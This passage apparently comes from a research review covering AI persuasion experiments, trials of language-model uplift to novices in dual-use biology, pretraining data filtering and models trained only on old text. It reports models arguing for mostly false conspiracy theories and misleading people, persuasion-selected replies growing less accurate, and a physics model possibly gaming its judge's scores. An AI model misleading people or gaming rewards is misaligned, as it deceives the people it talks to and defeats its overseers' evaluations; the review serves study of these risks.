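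Models can also use this ability to promote conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a theory they were unsure about with the chat-tuned GPT-4o, which had permission to lie. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory, and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so people evidently respond to whatever looks like evidence.

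Debunking a theory had a clear advantage over promoting it only when the researchers told the model to use accurate arguments. With that instruction, promoting a theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. The share of plainly false claims in the promotional conversations fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

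### Size, prompts, personalisation and selection

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) directly compared possible sources of persuasion. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which argued for one of 707 assigned positions. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the effect was the difference in final agreement between them and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

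| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of its 200-word message | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Ten times the computing power in pretraining | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Selecting persuasive replies, lightly tuned open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Selecting persuasive replies, developers' own tuned models | 0.6 | 9.8 |

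The effect of model size is the best evidence about pretraining. The researchers gave open models of many sizes the same light chat tuning on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, every tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points. The largest used roughly 5,000 times as much computing power as the smallest, so the trend implies a difference of nearly 7 points between them. Larger models in this group also made more accurate claims, as one would expect if they knew more.

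Among models that companies had tuned in their own ways, larger ones were no longer reliably more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness although they were about the same size. The fitted trend predicts that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.2 points. The comparison shows that later training can matter a great deal, but not which part of that training made the difference, because OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between the versions.

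Personalisation mattered little. The researchers tried adding a participant's views to the prompt, tuning models on conversations that included personal details, and using such details to select replies. None of these methods increased persuasion by more than a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But it found no clear benefit from interaction either, whereas the much larger *Science* study found that conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message.

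Answering a person's objection is also a kind of tailoring, but the model tailors its answer to what the person has just said. This requires knowledge of the subject and doesn't require guessing which argument suits a 45-year-old Conservative.

### Why more claims persuade more

The prompt to use facts persuaded people more than seven alternatives, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Moral appeals did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight prompts, the number of claims correlated with persuasion at 0.77, with an uncertainty range of 0.09 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

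This figure allows a rough test of the explanation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, personalisation and selection would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Conversations with that combination contained 22.5 claims, compared with 5.6 on average. At 0.3 points each, the 17 additional claims would add about 5 points, which is most of the 6.5-point difference.

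The number of claims explains less of the gain from selecting persuasive replies. On the lightly tuned open models, selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which should be worth about a third of a point, but the gain was 2.3 points. Selection must also have favoured better arguments, or something else that the count doesn't measure. The experiment assigned prompts at random but not the number of claims, so a prompt that asks for facts may also make a model more persuasive in other ways.

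More claims also meant more errors. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, according to a model with web search whose ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% with other prompts. In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. One plausible reason is that a model uses its best-known facts first and then relies on rarer ones, which it is more likely to get wrong.

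The errors probably did not persuade anyone. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Telling a Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because it raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

This result differs from the conspiracy experiments, where a ban on false claims removed most of the model's ability to promote a theory. The reason is probably the choice of topics. Most policy questions have plenty of real evidence on both sides, so a model gains little by inventing more. A model arguing that governments control people's behaviour with aircraft trails has very little real evidence to use.

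### Early contests with human persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while a partner tried to talk them into one of two answers. The partner was either a person paid a bonus for succeeding or the chat-tuned Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. Claude's lead was larger when the partner argued for the wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%) than for the right one (88.6% against 85.1%).

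Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about a point with each further question, apparently because people trusted the model less after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3, also chat-tuned, did no better than the human persuaders overall, although it too was better at misleading people.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 short debates between participants and either the chat-tuned GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, politics and other details, it had 81% higher odds than a human debater of winning greater agreement. Without those details, its lead over human debaters was small and could be due to chance. The paper first reported that personalisation made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but the *Author Correction* (2026)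 withdrew that finding after the researchers discovered a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without personal details could be due to chance (P = 0.07), so the study no longer contradicts the small effect of personalisation in the *Science* experiments.

GPT-4 also had instructions to write only one or two sentences per stage of the debate, so it could hardly overwhelm anyone with facts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results varied widely across such studies, with models winning some comparisons and losing others, and that differences in context explained much of the variation.

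*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues) tested models that argued for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted preferences more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a published summary. But advertisements last only seconds and can't respond to a viewer's objections, so the comparison doesn't show that models persuade better than skilled canvassers. Participants also knew the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is unclear how well the results apply to a real campaign.

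### World-champion debaters and professional canvassers

The strongest comparison of AI and human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The AI persuaders were prompted to use information and ranged from the chat-tuned GPT-4o to outcome-trained models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 fundraising conversations. All tried to shift opinions on ten British policy issues in a text chat.

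| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a tournament for online workers | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
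| AI limited to human speed and length | None | About 10 |
| AI | None | About 13 |

No individual did better than the average AI conversation. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. The coaching let debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

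The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it tied with the coached debaters instead of beating them. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion.

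On these issues, the models' advantage was mostly speed. The debaters had chosen the ten issues themselves and researched them for hours, so the models' broader knowledge helped little. Nobody could prepare that way for all 707 positions in the earlier study, so even a slowed-down model would probably beat the same debaters on a subject picked at random. That contest would test breadth better, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not run it.

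Some of the rules also held people back by stopping them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. These people were talking to strangers, so the results don't show whether a chatbot would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

### Opinions, actions and paid attention

Facts seem to matter less when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 could persuade people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, people who talked to a model were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group. Prompting the models to give facts about the issue was among the best of the strategies at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. It still raised signing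 by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies.

In the first experiment, the effect on opinions barely correlated with the effect on signing the petition (0.05) across 15 combinations of model and prompt. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, but the signatures they produced came mostly from existing supporters. Supporters who haven't signed may need a reminder or a push more than another argument.

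Models can nevertheless raise money. In the last of the contests between AI and experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to explain what a donation achieves, raised donations by 21 pence per person over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

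Changes of opinion faded too. In the *Science* study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Five to ten months after the expert contests, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead.

These experiments also paid people for their time, whereas a campaign would first have to get people to open the chat and keep reading. The contests with experts recruited their audience through a survey site at about £12 an hour, and the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants in the *Science* study could have left after two exchanges without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average, which suggests some real interest. But they had already signed up for a study, unlike most voters who get an unexpected message from a political party. The donations were real, but none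 of these experiments shows how a persuasive chatbot would affect an election result.

It is therefore fair to call current models superhuman at changing strangers' stated opinions in a single text conversation. They beat every person they faced, including some of the best debaters in the world. But it would be an overstatement to say that they can make people believe anything, or that their influence lasts.

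### What selecting for persuasion adds

None of these studies tested a base model, which would be hard to keep in a conversation. The closest evidence comes from the open Llama models in the *Science* study, which after pretraining were trained only to imitate ordinary conversations. They moved opinions by 7.3 points on average, about three-quarters of the 9.8 points for models that companies had tuned much more heavily. Pretraining and a little chat tuning are therefore enough to produce most of the effect.

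To select persuasive replies, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model chose one. This raised the Llama models' persuasive effect from 7.3 to about 9.6 points. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 to 9 points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

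As with repeated sampling in mathematics, the method doesn't change the chatbot, so the lightly tuned model could already write every winning reply. The reward model only picked which one to send. Picking replies this way helped the companies' own models much less, perhaps because their replies vary less, which leaves fewer distinct options. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a model directly for changing minds might go further, but the study did not test it.

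Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate but did not make the models significantly more persuasive. Selecting replies for their predicted persuasiveness made the models more persuasive but their claims 2.2 points less accurate.

That loss is small, but listeners are unlikely to correct it. In the contests with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Rewarding a system for changing minds would therefore do little to discourage false claims, unless developers also checked for them and penalised them.

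## What broad knowledge gives a novice in dual-use biology

Dual-use knowledge can be used for good or for harm. To make vaccines, virologists need to know how viruses grow, and someone who wanted to cause an outbreak would need to know much of the same. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the people who have this expertise are rarely the people who want to kill strangers. Governments and AI developers worry that a language model could give the expertise to someone who has only the motive. The model wouldn't need to discover anything, because what specialists already know would be enough.

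Uplift is how much better a person can do a task with a model than the same person could using only other sources. A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers usually compare two randomly assigned groups. Both groups can use the ordinary internet, but only one also gets a model. If the other group had no internet access, the measured uplift would include the benefit of facts that anyone can look up. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on trial methods, avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement, and a model that gives bad advice could make people do worse.

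The comparison also depends on what counts as the ordinary internet. Search engines now show AI-written summaries, so researchers have to block these for the control group. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023.

### What a novice may lack

A novice may not know what to do. Much of the information they need is in textbooks, papers and manuals, and a model that learned it in pretraining can put it together in one answer. Early sceptics argued that a search engine already gave access to the same pages. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting everything in one answer and trying, probably without success, to find the pieces.

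A novice may also need help working out why an experiment failed and what to change. A model can give some of this help, because scientists discuss common failures in manuals and on forums, and such text can be part of its training data. But the novice has to tell the model what happened, and may not notice the detail that matters or know the word for it.

Tacit knowledge is skill learned by practice and seldom written down. Some of it is unpublished advice, such as a warning an experienced colleague gives in passing, which a model can learn once somebody posts it online. The rest is manual or visual skill, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or seeing that cells look unhealthy, and reading a description of it can't replace practice.

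### Early trials and the virology test

The first trials tested written plans. In a 2024 study by RAND, an American think tank, 15 small teams played attackers, some with a language model and the web and some with the web alone. The difference between the two groups' plans could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.64), according to a table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). With so few teams, the study could have missed anything but a large effect. OpenAI's study of the same year, which used the chat-tuned GPT-4, found at most a mild benefit. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models much weaker than today's.

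The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, has 322 troubleshooting questions that describe a failed experiment and ask for the likely cause. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who helped design the test, told TIME (*AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*) that it covers things that experienced colleagues pass on and that may not be in any paper. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own areas, while OpenAI's outcome-trained o3 scored 43.8%.

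Strict marking helps explain the experts' surprisingly low score. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone who judged each statement correctly 75% of the time would get a five-statement question right only 24% of the time.

Models did not need outcome training to beat the experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat-tuned model, scored 26.9% in its June 2024 version and 33.6% in its October version. GPT-4.5, a chat-tuned model that OpenAI made mainly by scaling up pretraining, scored almost 10 points more than GPT-4o. Much of the ability therefore seems to come from pretraining, although none of these was a base model. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models and found that the top score on the questions without images more than quadrupled between late 2022 and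 April 2025.

Some safety researchers found these results alarming. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that high barriers to entry used to keep the number of capable people small, and that public models could now turn amateurs into a threat. But the test measures what a model can answer when an expert writes the question. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent model with one of the highest scores on the test's text-only questions, cautions that the test covers practical knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

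### Anthropic's trials of written plans

Anthropic found no significant uplift when it tested the chat-tuned Claude 3 with 30 experts in 2024, but its 2025 trial gave a different result. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

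People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Both models had been through outcome training. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stricter protections. A month later, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company expected some successors of o3 to reach its own high-risk category, according to Fortune (2025).

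A ratio like this is hard to interpret without the underlying scores. If the control group scored 5 out of 100, a score 2.53 times as high would be about 13, which would still mean a hopeless plan, but if the control group scored 35, it would be about 89. The groups were also so small that one unusually able participant could shift the ratio considerably.

Anthropic ran two further trials in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger outcome-trained model. In one, people who used it to write a laboratory protocol did better than people had with earlier models. In the other, biology PhD graduates tried to construct a complete catastrophic scenario. None produced a plan without critical shortcomings, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. Anthropic concluded the model mainly multiplies abilities people already have.

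### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten participants had no science background and answered short questions, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Each of them typically did one longer task, either with models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks. Those with model access could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers.

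The main result was that novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as novices with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 5% to a little over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone, about what guessing would earn on the shortest questions. With models they scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts.

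Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and more time might have narrowed the difference. The short-answer results came from only ten people, who knew which condition they were in.

On most tasks, the models alone did better than novices using them. In a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, novices with models scored 25.3%, and experts scored 32.5%. This suggests that the novices added little biology of their own and failed to get some of the information the models could provide, perhaps because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. About 81% of those with models reported getting direct answers to key questions. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where people with models beat the models alone, but a few participants had found the questions posted online.

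On one long virology task, novices with models did no better than those without. They scored 53.4% and 58.2% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the main published paper on the problem, and they suspect that this made the task mostly about reading rather than searching for information. The task had other problems, including missing instructions and some refusals by models, but the researchers' explanation is plausible. If models help mainly by finding and assembling information, they should help less when a person already has the right document.

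The models' safeguards did little to limit these gains, as 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of having had difficulty with them.

### Novices in a laboratory

In the same month, the non-profit Active Site published the largest public trial of novices doing physical laboratory work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave each person four hours of training in using language models. They then assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, without a teacher or a set of instructions.

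The participants attempted five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. Those with models could use any from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
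|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Typical task, estimated from all tasks together | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |

Only four people with models and five without completed the core tasks, too few to tell much about the size of any effect. The interval in the first row is consistent with models dividing the success rate by four or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but the actual rates were far lower, so the trial was much too small. Even if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting this.

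The researchers therefore also looked at partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the group without models reached each of 21 steps. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than people without them. The estimate in the last row combines evidence from all the tasks and suggests a modest benefit, but Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates. The estimate is best read as evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, since an effect above about 2.6 times looks unlikely.

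### Why the two results differ

At a computer, a novice can get full marks by copying a model's answer, but in a laboratory they still have to carry out the advice, notice what happened and describe it well enough to get more. Beginners have to supply the relevant details that questions in a virology test already include in the correct terms, and 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image.

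Tacit skill probably explains part of the difference. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows how to hold and move things. Over the weeks, people with models grew less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

But lack of tacit skill can't be the whole explanation. Growing cells was supposed to be hard without a mentor because it depends on clean technique and a trained eye, yet more than half the people with only the internet managed it. Participants had much more trouble with a task that involved analysing genetic sequences and choosing materials, which the models often got wrong. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the internet-only group's.

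Joe Torres, one of the senior researchers, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the participants' conversations also found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. An expert might have noticed these errors, but a novice usually could not. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, since they can ask more precise questions and check the answers.

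Why novices failed matters for predicting how much newer models will help them. If they failed mainly because they lacked hands-on practice, a more knowledgeable model would help them little. If they failed because the advice was wrong, the effect could grow as models improve, and the models in this trial are now more than a year old. People may also get better at using models, although participants who used them more did not do better at growing cells.

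The trial was easier than real misuse in some ways. Participants had a laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they could work only during the sessions and could not ask another person for help.

### Removing the knowledge before pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested where a model's ability in dual-use biology comes from by removing text on the subject before pretraining. Trials with people can't show this, because the models they use have been through several kinds of training. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, so any difference between them should come from the choice of text. These were essentially base models, with some instructional text in the last phase of training but no chat tuning.

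The filter started from a list of specialist terms. Its strictest version removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9% in the last phase. A gentler version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

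O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure what the models had lost. The questions covered knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a cloze version, which hides the options from the model.

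The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on the cloze version. Their scores on the multiple-choice version also fell, but by less. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. This is unusually direct evidence that the knowledge came from particular documents, and that developers can remove one area of a model's knowledge while keeping most of the rest.

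A low score might mean only that a model is reluctant to use what it knows. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining often achieve no more than this, and a little more training brings the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on related text, more than ten times as long as models protected by such methods. They evidently had to learn the subject almost from scratch. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports a still stronger effect in a smaller model, achieved by actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining as well as filtering.

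The hidden-city experiments described earlier raised the possibility that a model could reconstruct a removed fact from scattered hints. The filtered models did little of this, but they were small, and the filter removed a whole subject, including most of the hints. In models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance in the removed field more for larger models, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). This suggests that larger models do not infer more of the missing material, though the result may not hold above that size.

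The filtered models did perform well when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, putting the relevant abstract in the prompt, and the unfiltered model also performed well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the general ability to read a scientific passage and answer questions about it, which the models had learned from the rest of their training text.

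Filtering is therefore less useful against a user who already has the right documents, or a model that can search for them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model probably adds little in such cases, because the person could use the same search tool. Their argument fits the long virology task, where models did not help people who already had the main paper. It is less convincing when the information is scattered across many papers, because much of the work is then finding and combining the pieces.

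A company could leave dual-use material out of its model's training data and still let trusted scientists use it by giving them a database for the model to read. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead proposes a single training run that produces one version of the model with the knowledge and one without.

These experiments tested models on factual questions and did not measure uplift in people. Nobody has yet compared how novices perform with filtered and unfiltered versions of a frontier model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading developers do some basic filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

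### Assessments in late 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was treating its strongest models as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wanted to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same outcome-trained model with different safeguards, describes this as a cautious judgement, because it is hard to be sure whether a model can give that much help. Anthropic considers the risk low but not negligible with its safeguards in place. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon.

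Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than two and a half times the experts' average. But biology experts who tried to misuse it gave its help a median rating of only 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. A rating of 2 indicates that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. It tended to start with optimistic plans and revise them when challenged, so people who knew enough to challenge it caught more of its errors.

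A defensive exercise shows how breadth can help people who already have some training. Five teams, each with a PhD biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise doesn't measure uplift, because no comparison group worked without a model.

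Some of the people who test these systems are very worried. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said a chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Such answers are a serious concern when the user is a novice, because beginners often don't know what to ask. Relman thought the safeguards the company then added were insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks.

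Other specialists think chatbots have changed the risk less. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers their net effect so far relatively limited, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr. Analysts in the same article worry more about future models trained directly on biological data. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London sees a more immediate risk from organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff. In Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, she says AI amplifies their expertise without removing the need for it. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping.

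Both sides accept that models supply information well and that practical work remains difficult. They disagree about how many people fail only because they lack information, and about how much a small increase in the number of capable people matters. Someone who fears a single catastrophic attack may consider even a 1.4-fold increase in success too much. A sceptic can answer that a tiny chance multiplied by 1.4 is still tiny, and that the increase may not be real. The existing trials can't settle the disagreement, because they measure separate tasks rather than completed attacks, which are extremely rare.

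Larger trials with current models would at least narrow the range. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of Anthropic's September assessment, encouraged the company to expand its trials with people and conduct independent risk assessments. In November 2026, the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

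## Where broad knowledge falls short: new theories and long projects

Specialists already knew all the information about viruses that the language models gave novices. Producing a new theory is harder, because it may depend on an idea that no document contains. In 1911 nobody had written that gravity is the curvature of space and time, so a model trained on writing from that time could not have recalled it. The model might still have derived the idea from the rest of its training data.

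### Models trained only on old text

Ordinary models can't show whether this is possible, since any model that explains general relativity today was trained on many texts about it. Recent discoveries raise a similar problem, because outsiders usually can't search a model's training data to check whether it already contained a supposedly new idea. This is one reason Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that claims of new science from language models are not yet rigorous enough to refute.

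Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a cleaner test: train a model only on text up to 1911 and see whether it can discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. But Einstein realised in 1907 that acceleration mimics gravity, and he had published the idea by 1911, so the model could have read the central physical insight and would mainly have to find the right mathematics for it. A cutoff of 1906 would test whether the model could reach the insight itself.

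*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, the largest model of this kind at the time. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. For comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and the same amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were about equally good at basic language and number tasks.

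Researchers tested how well talkie anticipated the future by measuring how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to it, using the pretraining penalty adjusted for text length. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A model that could predict the Cold War would presumably have shown less surprise at descriptions of it. But unfamiliar words also raise the penalty, and a description of a satellite launch contains words that hardly anyone used in 1930.

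Writing computer programs tests more directly whether a model can go beyond its training text, since talkie's should contain nothing about digital computers. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few Python programs and, using the pass@k method again, gave them 100 tries at each new problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though larger vintage models did slightly better. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

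The most interesting success was a program for decoding a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. The prompt contained the program for encoding, and talkie changed its plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It may understand them, but shift ciphers are ancient, and a one-character change is fairly easy to find in 100 tries.

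Michael Hla's project *Machina Mirabilis* came closer to addressing Hassabis's question. Hla trained a model with about 3.3 billion parameters on text from before 1900 and tested its ideas about physics. Before reinforcement learning, its answers favoured classical concepts. Afterwards, some of them contained hints of later ones. But the training rewarded answers that a judge scored highly, so the model may have learned to get higher scores without getting better at physics.

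Even an honest judge's scores can carry hints from after the cutoff, because a judge has to know relativity to recognise a step towards it. This can happen even if the training text contains no such hints.

### Leaks, bad scans and small libraries

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained another such model, TypewriterLM, and compared it with the others. The ARC tests in their comparison consist of school science questions, and HellaSwag asks which continuation of a short text makes sense. Guessing gets about 25% on each. These are all base models:

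| Base model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

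Hla's base model scored no better than chance on the harder school science questions, so we shouldn't expect it to reinvent physics. Some of the gap between old and modern models comes from how the tests are worded. Rewriting part of HellaSwag in the style of the 1800s raised the score of Hla's model from 32% to 36% and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 66% to 54%, which still leaves a large difference in ability.

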